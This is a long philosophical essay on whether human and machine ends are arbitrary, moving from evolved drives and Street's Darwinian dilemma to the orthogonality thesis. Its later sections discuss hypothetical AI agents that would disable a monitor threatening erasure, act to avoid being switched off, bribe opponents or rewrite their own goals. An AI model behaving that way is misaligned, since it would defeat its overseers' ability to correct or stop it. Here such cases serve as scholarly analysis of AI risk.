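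Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting. Each time a particular metal lever slid into the cage, 12 rats received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, in their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

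The researchers then gave the rats two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

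Although the rats had learned that the lever signalled salt, they can't have learned from experience that salt is good when the body lacks sodium, because they had not tasted the solution since the injections. In earlier experiments, sodium-depleted rats often had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that had once brought it to them. The inborn link between sodium need and salt may therefore make cues for salt attractive without helping a rat plan how to get it.

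Brain recordings are consistent with this. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, when a rat has enough sodium, the taste of salt reduces the activity of certain dopamine neurons, which are involved in reward. When the rat is short of sodium, the taste of salt makes these neurons more active than the taste of sugar does.

### Ends that no longer serve fitness

Heylighen says that natural selection removes organisms that make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. This is true only if the mistakes reduce the number of offspring they have and selection has enough time to act. In the berry example, a 5 per cent advantage took about 180 generations to spread, or about 4,500 years for humans. A liking for sugar and fat helped people find energy when it was scarce. But cheap sugar has been common for only a few centuries, and much of the harm it does comes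 after people have had their children.

Learning can also attach an animal to things that never helped it. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever throughout the experiment, although the lever gave them no nourishment and the sugar arrived in their mouths whatever they did. The ability to learn which cues predict food is useful in general, which is enough to explain why rats have it, even though it can attach them to useless objects. Human attachments can similarly outlast their usefulness, as Schmidtz expects his love of writing to do.

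Culture adds ends that can spread even when they reduce fitness. Suppose the members of a religious order have no children, but each persuades two young people to join during his lifetime. The order will grow, although its way of life would disappear in a generation if people could only inherit it from their parents. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three parts. People share some, such as attachment and playfulness, with other mammals. Human thought reworks these, and several thousand years of social history add a great deal more. The wish to complete a set of stamps, for example, has far more to do with history than with biology.

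These cases limit the claim that a drive's function explains it. In biology, the function of a feature is usually the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A taste for sugar can have the function of directing people to scarce energy even if it now mostly makes them ill, because its function depends on what it did for their ancestors. The stamp collector's end has no function of this kind. Evolution may help explain why people enjoy gathering and ordering things, but it doesn't explain why the collector wants a particular stamp. That explanation requires facts about the postal service, the hobby and perhaps an uncle who gave him an album.

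### Stories made up after the fact

Critics of evolutionary psychology complain that it is too easy to invent an explanation for a trait once one knows that people have it. For example, one could say that generosity won our ancestors friends, or that meanness saved food for their children. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin famously made a version of this complaint in 1979, and it is often justified.

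But a claim that something is an adaptation can be false. As Symons notes, a biologist who makes it is saying that the feature had an advantage over its alternatives and that this advantage helped to produce it. The whiteness of bones is a by-product, because the calcium salts that make bones hard also happen to be white, though someone could make up a story about why white bones were useful. To identify adaptations, biologists look for features that fit a problem too precisely for luck to be a likely explanation, as the parts of an eye fit the behaviour of light.

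A theory gains more support from predicting a result than from explaining it afterwards. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected his paper with Koelling, so the researchers repeated the experiment using the size and flavour of food pellets instead of the light and the taste of the water. If rats are prepared to connect flavour with illness, the same pattern should appear, and it did. If one-day-old pups had connected sickness with cardboard as readily as with taste, that would have been evidence against an inborn preparation, but they did not.

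Comparisons between species provide another check. Atran, in *Adaptationism for Human Cognition*, thinks the search for adaptations to particular tasks works best where there is evidence of *homology*, meaning that different species inherited a trait from a common ancestor. Thirst and the care of infants are good candidates, because so many mammals have them. An explanation of something only humans do is much harder to test, because there is no related species with the same behavior to compare.

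These experiments show that rats have drives that fit their needs and that their own experience does not explain. The conclusion that natural selection produced these drives is an inference, not a direct observation of the rats' ancestors, and it rests on the lack of any other known process that regularly produces such a fit. Chance can also make a trait common, but it does not tend to make the trait useful, and an interest in salt is very useful to a salt-depleted rat.

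The complaint about invented stories also matters less to the question of arbitrariness than to biology. If a drive turned out to be a by-product or a product of upbringing, biologists would have been wrong about its function, but the drive would still have a systematic cause, so it would not be patternless. Some individual tastes, such as one person's preference for green over blue, may be largely due to chance, but thirst, disgust at bitter food and the appetite for salt are not.

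Explaining why a drive exists does not provide a normative reason to follow it. A child who spits out bitter medicine is acting on a mechanism that protected her ancestors from poison, but she has good reason to swallow it. Heylighen explains the human appetite for power and status in much the same way as the taste for sweetness, as a result of competition for scarce resources. If such an origin were enough to justify a drive, it would justify a tyrant's wish to crush his rivals as well as a thirsty man's wish to drink. Whether a drive's origin can count against an end is a separate question.

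## Whether an end is undermined by knowing that it could have been different

Natural selection gave people many of their drives, and a different history would have given them others. Some people find this unsettling, much like discovering that they hold an opinion because of where they went to school.

G. A. Cohen discusses an opinion of this sort in "Paradoxes of Conviction", the first chapter of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a young man he could have studied philosophy at Harvard, but he went to Oxford, where he came to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an analytic sentence, because anyone who understands the words can apparently tell that it is true. "Ophthalmologists are ill-humored" is synthetic, because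 one would also have to know something about ophthalmologists to tell whether it is true. W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard, doubted that the distinction was real. Cohen noticed that most people of his generation who had studied there doubted it too, and concluded that he probably would have as well if he had gone there. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

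The agreement of his Oxford colleagues could not reassure Cohen. Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, who taught there, had defended the analytic-synthetic distinction partly by arguing that people agree about how to apply it. Pigden replies in *Two Dogmatists* that people can draw a distinction in the same way even if no real difference lies behind it. Cohen could not simply point to his arguments either, because his contemporaries at Harvard knew them and found them weak. The woman who believes that smoking causes cancer is in a better position, because her evidence would convince people who grew up almost anywhere.

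### Whether ends are like beliefs

Learning that you would have held a belief whether or not it was true undermines that belief. If a woman reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then discovers that the needle has been stuck there for years, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but she no longer has a reason to think so. Cohen worried that an Oxford education might likewise give people beliefs whether or not they were true.

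Now suppose she grows roses because her grandmother did, and would have kept bees if her grandmother had. On Hume's view, her desire to grow roses isn't true or false, so learning where it came from can't show that it is false. She might give up the desire if it depended on a false belief, such as that the family had grown roses for centuries. Otherwise she can accept this explanation of her desire and keep growing roses.

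A value-based theorist will point out that the rose grower also believes roses are worth growing, and that her grandmother might have passed on this belief whether or not it was true. Learning that she got it from her grandmother is therefore a problem for her only if she thinks the worth of growing roses depends on something besides her own attitudes. Sharon Street's best-known argument extends this reasoning to nearly everything people value.

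### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value. A realist in her sense believes that some truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, hold regardless of anyone's evaluative attitudes, including the attitudes they would have after reflection.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
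2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value, or it has none.
3. If it has none, selection has pushed people's judgements in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would take an extraordinary coincidence for most of them to be true.
4. If it has some relation, the realist will presumably say that our ancestors left more descendants because they could grasp truths about value. But this is a worse scientific explanation than one that leaves such truths out.
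5. So realists must accept either that most of our value judgements are probably false or that a poor scientific explanation is correct.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and that a kindness calls for one in return. They could have thought that a kindness calls for an injury, but creatures who acted on that idea would have left few offspring. She thinks people inherit cruder tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than the judgements themselves. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, and if the tendencies had been very different, people's judgements would have been too. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that the circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Street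 admits that the details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on the broad outline being correct.

Street illustrates the third premise with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may object that people can correct for selection's influence by reflecting on their values, and that they have given up many values as a result. She replies that people can assess one value judgement only by relying on others, which selection also influenced. Her reply works only if that influence was thorough. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that selection can't easily explain the principle of giving equal weight to everyone's good, strangers included, and that reflection could start from this principle. But people might have reached it by extending a sympathy that first evolved for relatives.

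The fourth premise compares two explanations. Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured giraffes for their long necks. Street thinks it is simpler to say that value judgements link circumstances to useful responses. Just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the feeling that one favour calls for another leads people to cooperate. Her explanation works whether or not people should return favours. By contrast, we can't explain why it was useful to believe that a lion was near without mentioning that a lion often was.

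Not everyone thinks the realist loses this comparison. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. The idea is most plausible if value is a natural feature, such as whatever makes cooperation last, because selection can respond to natural features. A realist who says this still has to explain how she knows that this feature is value. She will probably rely on judgements about particular cases, which are among those Street has called into question.

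The most influential realist reply is that our value judgements can be related to the truths about value even if selection did not track those truths. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) considers two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then people's value judgements will often be true, because selection made people enjoy many of the things that helped them reproduce, and people tend to think that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is not usually good, then our value judgements are badly wrong, and a realist should admit it. In either case, Skarsaune concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about how people know what is good.

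Skarsaune finds a real gap in the fourth premise, but the reply doesn't help a person tell which of the two cases she is in. If she says that pain is obviously bad, Street can answer that selection would have made it seem obvious anyway. A realist might respond that nobody can check a basic source of belief without relying on it, since we use our eyes even to test our eyes. But a person can fail an eye test, for example by being unable to read the bottom line of a chart. Someone who argues from the badness of pain to the reliability of her judgement that pain is bad could not have reached any other conclusion. So Skarsaune shows that realism is compatible with our evolutionary history, but not that our ends are good.

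Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a course on reasons for belief, argues that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street later accepted that the argument extends this far. People who find the extension absurd will conclude that the argument is flawed, while those who accept it can't dismiss ends as arbitrary merely because our standards for judging them have a causal history, unless they are willing to dismiss science on the same ground.

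Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. Selection made parents care about their children, and parents have reason to look after them because they care and would still care after reflection. The match between our evolved attitudes and the truths about value is then no coincidence, since the truths come from the attitudes. A person can still be wrong about her reasons, because she may not have noticed what her other values imply. If we had evolved like lions, we would have had different reasons, but that does not weaken the reasons we have. The view still implies that a coherent Caligula who valued torturing people would have reason to torture them.

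### Nagel on stepping back

A mother who accepts Street's conclusion may go on caring for her child and still feel that something is missing. In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel begins by rejecting two explanations of this feeling. The first is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that, by the same token, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present actions won't matter then. The second is that life is short, but he argues that an absurd life of seventy years would be no better if it lasted for ever.

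In everyday life, a situation is absurd when what someone is earnestly doing clashes with the facts, as when a man declares his love over the telephone to a recorded message. Nagel thinks human life as a whole contains a similar clash. People can't help taking their lives seriously, since they have to make plans and give some things more attention than others. But they can also watch themselves as they might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand, and then everything they are serious about looks optional. They can't permanently give up either attitude. A mouse's life isn't absurd, because a mouse can't step back and look at itself in this way.

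Joining a larger enterprise doesn't remove the problem, because people can step back from a revolution or the service of God in the same way. Nagel imagines learning that other creatures were raising human beings for food. We would have a part in a larger plan, but few of us would feel that it gave our lives meaning.

Nagel denies that people should therefore abandon their ends. When a woman steps back and looks at her career from a distance, she stops using the standards by which anything seems important. She hasn't found something more important than her career, and she has no standard left by which giving it up would be an improvement. Nagel compares her to someone who can't refute the sceptic about the external world but keeps her ordinary beliefs, perhaps with a little irony. He argues that if nothing matters from far enough away, then that fact doesn't matter either, so he recommends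 the same irony towards our ends rather than despair or the defiance that Albert Camus admired.

This is a good answer to anyone who confuses having no reason for an end with having a reason against it, but it doesn't establish that the detached view is accurate. Someone who listened to a symphony only as changes in air pressure would not hear a melody, but that wouldn't show that the melody was an illusion. Nagel later argued, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that pain still looks bad from an impersonal point of view. If he is right, relieving pain remains a worthwhile end from that point of view, even if collecting stamps does not.

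### The Pebblesorters

Nagel allows that our ends look arbitrary from outside. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whose standards a person would be using to call them arbitrary from there. His answer draws on a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008), about a species whose members care above all about making heaps of the correct size. They approve of heaps of 23 and 29 but can't explain what makes a heap correct. A leader called Biko declared that 91 was correct, but later generations disagreed and scattered all such heaps. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

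A reader can work out that the Pebblesorters approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles, though they haven't noticed this themselves. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) therefore fail their standard. A group of cynics, the Heap Relativists, hold that opinions about heaps are only fashions. They are wrong, because opinion has moved towards a definite mathematical property. But nothing in the story gives anyone else a reason to care about that property.

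In an essay he published a few days later, Yudkowsky used the Pebblesorters to answer the charge that human morality is arbitrary.

1. To call an act arbitrary is to say that it needs a justification and has none.
2. People can judge whether something has a justification only by some standard.
3. By human standards, sorting pebbles is arbitrary. By the Pebblesorters' standards, dividing a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 has an obvious justification, whereas music is pointless.
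4. No standard belongs to nobody, so a human who asks whether human ends are arbitrary has to use the standards she has.
5. By those standards, caring about people is not arbitrary.

Yudkowsky marks the Pebblesorters' words with a "p" to keep the two standards apart. Saving a drowning child is right but not p-right, and dividing the heap of 38 is p-right but not right. Humans and Pebblesorters can both accept this, just as they can agree about which numbers are prime and which actions save children. In his view, they agree on these facts but care about different ones, so a fight between them over a planet would be a conflict of aims.

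Yudkowsky denies that this is relativism, though it sounds like it. On a simple relativist view, what "right" refers to depends on the speaker, as with "here", so a Pebblesorter who calls sorting pebbles "right" is speaking the truth. Yudkowsky uses "right" for one fixed thing, which includes people being alive, happy and free to run their own lives. On his view, murder would still be wrong if a drug made everyone enjoy it, just as 91 would not have become prime if Biko's followers had stayed in power.

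The difference matters for a familiar complaint about relativism. In *How Relativism Got Meta*, Sepielli finds it very strange that the wrongness of an assault should depend on what an onlooker in another time and place thinks, and not on the attacker and the victim. He adds that it doesn't help to appeal to what the onlooker would think under ideal conditions, or to the attitudes people actually have. Yudkowsky can say that the assault is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and that human attitudes explain only why people have a word for such things and care about them.

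### What a Pebblesorter could reply

A Pebblesorter can repeat every step of this argument. One reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* made this point in a sequel, where a Pebblesorter researcher answers a Heap Relativist with Yudkowsky's argument. The researcher explains that "right" just means the standard Pebblesorters use for heaps, so if humans are content with a heap of nine, then humans aren't right. The researcher then builds a machine that applies the standard perfectly, and it turns the Pebblesorters into pebbles.

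Yudkowsky thinks humans are better than Pebblesorters, but accepts that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans. If the argument works equally well for both, it can't show that human ends have a kind of support that the Pebblesorters' ends lack, except by human standards. Still, it does show that an end isn't ungrounded just because it is contingent.

Another reader of the fable separated two claims about arbitrariness that are easily confused. Judgements within a moral system need not be arbitrary, any more than it is arbitrary that 13 is prime, but it is arbitrary which system a species has. Yudkowsky would ask by what standard it is arbitrary. The reader could answer that he isn't using a standard, and means only that no reason independent of all such systems favours one of them. This is close to what "ungrounded" means in the debate between Street and the realists. Yudkowsky doesn't refute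 this claim, but thinks it was a mistake to want such a reason.

Yudkowsky's use of words is also open to criticism, because reserving "right" for the human standard doesn't change the fact that different agents have different standards. Similarly, a physicist could decide to use "time" only for time as clocks on Earth measure it. An astronaut who returned from a fast journey and reported that one year had passed, when five had passed on Earth, would then be wrong, but the length of the journey would still depend on the frame of reference. This criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks Yudkowsky has refuted relativism by defining a word. His view still differs from relativism in its practical advice. On his view, a human who meets a Pebblesorter dismantling a hospital for its stones need not wonder whether this is right for Pebblesorters.

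His answer also assumes that people share a standard. The Pebblesorters all care about primes, whether they know it or not, so a skilled enough mathematician could settle their disputes. One of his readers doubted that people who disagree share a standard in this way. If two people use "right" for different things, they differ as a human and a Pebblesorter do, and they can't settle their dispute by argument. Shared drives make some agreement likely, but culture has added a great deal to them, and nobody knows how much agreement would remain if people thought as carefully as they could.

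Another objection is that the two cases are not perfectly symmetrical. A person under torture finds his own state terrible and wants it to stop, so a Pebblesorter who ignored him would be ignoring another creature's judgement, whereas a heap of eight pebbles has no judgement for a human to ignore. This difference is real, and it fits Nagel's later view of pain. Still, a Pebblesorter could understand it completely and not care, so it can't by itself give the Pebblesorter a motive to stop the torture.

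Yudkowsky's reply shows that the charge of arbitrariness has no force for an agent who already cares about something, but it does not show that the charge is false. Cohen could not have used the same reply at Oxford, because he and his contemporaries at Harvard were trying to answer the same question, and each side thought the other was wrong. The two countries in the fable were in a similar position, which is why a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19 could end their war, though it would not persuade a human to start sorting pebbles.

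An end is more easily undermined by its history when its holder thinks that people without it are mistaken. A mother knows that she would have loved a different child if she had had one, but this needn't trouble her, since her love, as Frankfurt saw, never depended on comparing her child with others. A man who despises his neighbours' religion because his parents did should be more troubled, since he thinks his neighbours are wrong. Cohen was more deeply concerned with convictions like this man's. His parents were Communists, and he knew that his belief in equality owed a great deal to them. He thought that people who rejected equality were mistaken about justice, so he had to consider that with other parents he might have been one of them. That gave him reason to re-examine his arguments, but not yet reason to stop caring about equality.

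## The thesis that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that sufficient intelligence guarantees that a machine will work out what is right and do it. People sometimes expect that it would, much as a Pebblesorter might expect a sufficiently clever machine to build only correct heaps because cleverer Pebblesorters make fewer mistakes about them.

### Bostrom's statement and Yudkowsky's two forms

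The orthogonality thesis is named after the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Bostrom puts intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong also leaves out goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five years to check. He then focuses on high intelligence, because anyone who can build a clever agent with a given goal can also make it stupider.

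In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The *weak* form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, provided that someone could work out how to achieve it. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The *strong* form adds that such an agent would face no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal, so it would not have to be twisted, inefficient or unable to think clearly about itself. If engineers could build a brilliant paperclip maker only by preventing it from ever asking whether paperclips matter, the weak form could still be true, but the strong form would be false.

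Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction, about environments. Their strong thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in every environment. Their weak thesis is that each such combination is possible in at least one environment. They argue that a paperclip maker with powerful rivals might make more clips if it rewrote its own goals so that the rivals could trust it. This counts against their strong thesis but not their weak one, because an agent without rivals would have no such motive. The argument hardly counts against Yudkowsky's strong form, since an agent that wanted to cure diseases might have to rewrite its goals for the same reason.

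### Arguments for the thesis

Bostrom begins with the variety of possible minds, and thinks that all human minds form a small cluster among them. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, for example, but their brains had the same layers and types of neuron. Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million possible minds, and someone who claims that none of them wants to make paperclips has to be right about every one.

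This is a good reason to distrust people who say what all minds must want. But a large collection need not contain everything. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none is prime. Arbital's entry concedes that a sceptic could use the same argument to show that some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may exist, but it would probably be bad at engineering. The size of the space therefore supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, in which minds with strange goals exist but may all be feeble.

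Yudkowsky uses another example to show that a paperclip maker need not be incompetent. An alien credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could plan for this without special difficulty, by predicting how many clips each plan would produce and looking for one with a high number. We would also remember to eat, and study metals if that helped. An agent that wanted clips for their own sake could reason in the same way. Wanting paperclips would not spoil its predictions as believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would, because a factory's output doesn't depend on whether paperclips are worth having.

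The example shows that planning for paperclips is tractable, which is most of what the weak form requires. It doesn't quite show that making paperclips could be an agent's final end, since the people in the example want the money. Armstrong suggests a way to close this gap. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything the gunman orders. An engineer could build a similar threat into a single machine by combining a capable planner that wants above all to survive with a simple monitor that erases the planner if it makes too few clips. The machine as a whole would pursue paperclips with all the planner's skill, although a clever planner might try to disable the monitor. This supports the weak form better than the strong one, because a design in which one part threatens another is rather twisted.

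Some mathematical descriptions of ideal agents do not specify a goal. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is a formula for an agent that learns about its environment and chooses the actions that maximise a given utility function. Armstrong says that no other agent would outperform AIXI by more than a fixed margin, whichever utility function it was given. No computer could run AIXI, and even its computable variants would need an impractically large amount of computing power.

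If such agents are possible in principle, intelligence does not require a particular goal. This supports the weak form, but Armstrong omits a qualification. Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, one of the computable variants, can only have goals about its sensory data, such as a reward signal. An engineer could easily make it pursue pictures of diamonds, but not actual diamonds.

The strong form also requires agents efficient enough to be practical. Yudkowsky says nobody knows of a reason why efficient designs should exist for agents that promote happiness but not for agents that make paperclips. That is fair, but there could be an obstacle nobody has found. According to Arbital, in early 2017 the latest designs for agents that can reason about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n took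 2^(2ⁿ) steps, increasing n from 4 to 5 would raise the number of steps from 65,536 to more than 4 billion.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, pressed this point in comments on the entry. He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a crude search with unlimited computing power. If the agents had to be as efficient as any other agent with the same resources, he thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high. He also thought that if there was a goal efficient agents could not have, it was more likely to be human values than paperclips. So the strong form could fail in a way that would make AI more dangerous.

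Armstrong tries to place the burden of proof on people who deny the thesis. He says they must name some goal G and accept several claims about it, including these:

- No efficient agent with goal G could exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even if it had a million years.
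- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

These claims sound very unlikely. But Armstrong says they all follow from the first, so they show how much it implies rather than giving further reasons to doubt it. Someone who thinks that every highly intelligent agent would see that paperclips are worthless, and act accordingly, already accepts all four claims when G is making paperclips.

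Armstrong is more persuasive about the machines that people might build. He considers *convergence*, the claim that every superintelligence of human design would have one of a few goals, even if its designers knew this and did everything they could to prevent it. If convergence were true, a gang that wanted an AI to rob banks might always end up with one that refused. Armstrong accepts that his case is weaker against *incompleteness*, the claim that no such machine could have certain goals. Incompleteness would refute a thesis about every goal, though Bostrom's "more or less" allows a few exceptions.

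### What a moral realist can accept

None of these arguments implies that all ends are equally justified. Bostrom's thesis is only about which agents could exist, though Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain it as if it meant that "any goal is as good as any other". The possibility of a brilliant poisoner doesn't show that poisoning people is as good as curing them. Yudkowsky adds that a paperclip maker need not disagree with us about what is valuable. It works out how many clips an action will produce and never considers whether the action is justified, so its behaviour is no evidence about which ends are justified.

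A moral realist can accept the thesis. One participant in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, is "very much a moral realist" and still accepts it. This participant grants that an AI could work out that making paperclips is wrong, but sees no reason why knowing this would change its behaviour.

Hume would have agreed with the thesis, because he thought no belief could move an agent without a desire. Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about this, for any of three reasons. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or engineers might build a system so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

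The thesis does conflict with one form of *moral internalism*, a family of views that connect moral judgement with motivation. A common version holds that when someone calls an act right, part of what she claims is that it motivates her. Arbital's entry rejects a much stronger version, "universalist moral internalism", which holds that what is right must motivate every being that understands it. This stronger version is false if a paperclip maker could understand what is right and go on making clips.

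In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues that even quite strong forms of internalism offer little protection against a dangerous machine. Some internalists hold that a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it if she is psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither. Others hold that she will be motivated without any such condition. They usually say that amoralists, people who can give excellent moral advice but have no inclination to follow it, do not make genuine moral judgements. They could say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but that would not make the machine less dangerous.

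So a universalist internalist also has to show that a machine could not be highly intelligent without making genuine moral judgements. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 41 per cent did so for internalism. At most a minority of these specialists, then, hold the combination of views that this argument against Bostrom requires.

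### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon object to how people use the orthogonality thesis in an argument that AI could destroy humanity, but they do not reject the thesis outright.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

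Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who assert the first premise mean *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second premise is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to reach given goals. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

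If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, they doubt the second, because general intelligence seems to include the ability to question one's goals. A woman whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could ask herself whether it was worth doing and then stop.

If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt the first one. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, endangers nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. A dangerous successor would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. But if it can have these thoughts, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

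Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything that a human can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Suppose someone tells the Go player that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the claim is also false, and a clever machine won't believe it. If it means less pleasure or more suffering in the world, the machine may well agree, but it doesn't care about suffering.

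One participant in the *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* discussion tells a story to show what this would be like from the inside. In it, you are certain that everyone is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious figures in a simulation. If White wins a game of Go, the prisoners will go free, and if Black wins, their captors will torture them forever. You would gladly bribe the figure playing Black to lose, take great care to stay alive, and be impatient with anyone who told you that some things matter more than the game.

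Someone in this position would have the thoughts that Müller and Cannon attribute to the dangerous machine, dismiss the others they say it should have, and be no less intelligent than before. But she has an excellent further reason to want White to win. The story shows that a general intelligence can direct everything it knows towards one goal, but it doesn't show that such an intelligence would never question the goal.

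Müller and Cannon can point out that people question their goals and sometimes change them. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could do this, but expects it to judge any new goal by its current one, and so to keep its current goal except in unusual situations. He suggests that people are more flexible partly because they don't clearly know what they want. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because a man who works out what being a good father means to him may be making a vague goal definite rather than discovering a precise one he had all along.

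Häggström also admits that his defence is partly circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. This reply assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that sort, which is one of the points in dispute.

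One participant in the discussion offered AIXI-tl as an agent with very broad intelligence and a fixed goal. Another replied that it can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that an agent could reason about them and leave them unchanged. This reply is correct, but AIXI-tl still counts against Müller and Cannon's suggestion that once a machine can think about the world outside the board, it would be arbitrary if it could not reflect on its goals. AIXI-tl would model whatever environment it found itself in and never evaluate its own utility function. So the first ability is possible without the second, at least in an agent far too large to build. Neither paper settles whether the same is true of a machine that people could build.

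### Whether a great reasoner would be good

Müller and Cannon try not to assume that there are objective moral truths. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, relies on them openly. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Some things, such as pleasure, are objectively worth pursuing, and paperclips are not.
2. An agent with enormous general reasoning ability would discover this, as it would discover the truths of mathematics.
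3. An agent that recognises that its goal is irrational will be motivated to change it.
4. So such an agent would give up making paperclips.

Häggström calls this combination of realism, moral knowledge and motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and concedes that most of his own reasoning fails if it is true. Anti-realists reject the first premise, and the debate over Street's argument has not settled who is right.

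The comparison with mathematics in the second premise is weaker than it looks. A machine that made mistakes in arithmetic would contradict itself or build bridges that fell down, but the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays does neither. One reader of the essay compares moral systems to geometries. People once assumed that Euclid's geometry was the only possible one, but mathematicians later found others that were equally consistent. If reasoning only removes inconsistencies, an agent that begins with strange enough ends may never arrive at ours. A realist can reply that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths, and that this is how they know the man is making a mistake. But then she must explain why a machine that was superb at prediction and planning would have to share this ability.

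Readers of the essay attacked the third premise by comparing the machine to a psychopath, who may know what other people consider wrong and not care. The essay answers that most humans suffer from weakness of will, whereas a fully rational AI would not. But Bostrom's thesis is about means-ends reasoning, and this answer relies on the kind of rationality that Parfit thinks the man with the operation lacks. If being fully rational includes responding to every normative reason, the third premise may be true by definition, but we can no longer use it to predict what a highly intelligent machine would do.

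The author makes a better argument in the replies to readers. Someone could make a machine that reasons well in general but plays chess badly, yet most machines that reason well will also play chess well. Similarly, the simplest way to produce great intelligence might also produce good values. This is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, since a clever paperclip maker could still exist, but it would count against the strong form if building one took extra work. Dung discusses Peter Railton's related suggestion that learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on the same capacities as learning about the rest of the world. Cognitive deficits in psychopaths provide some evidence for this.

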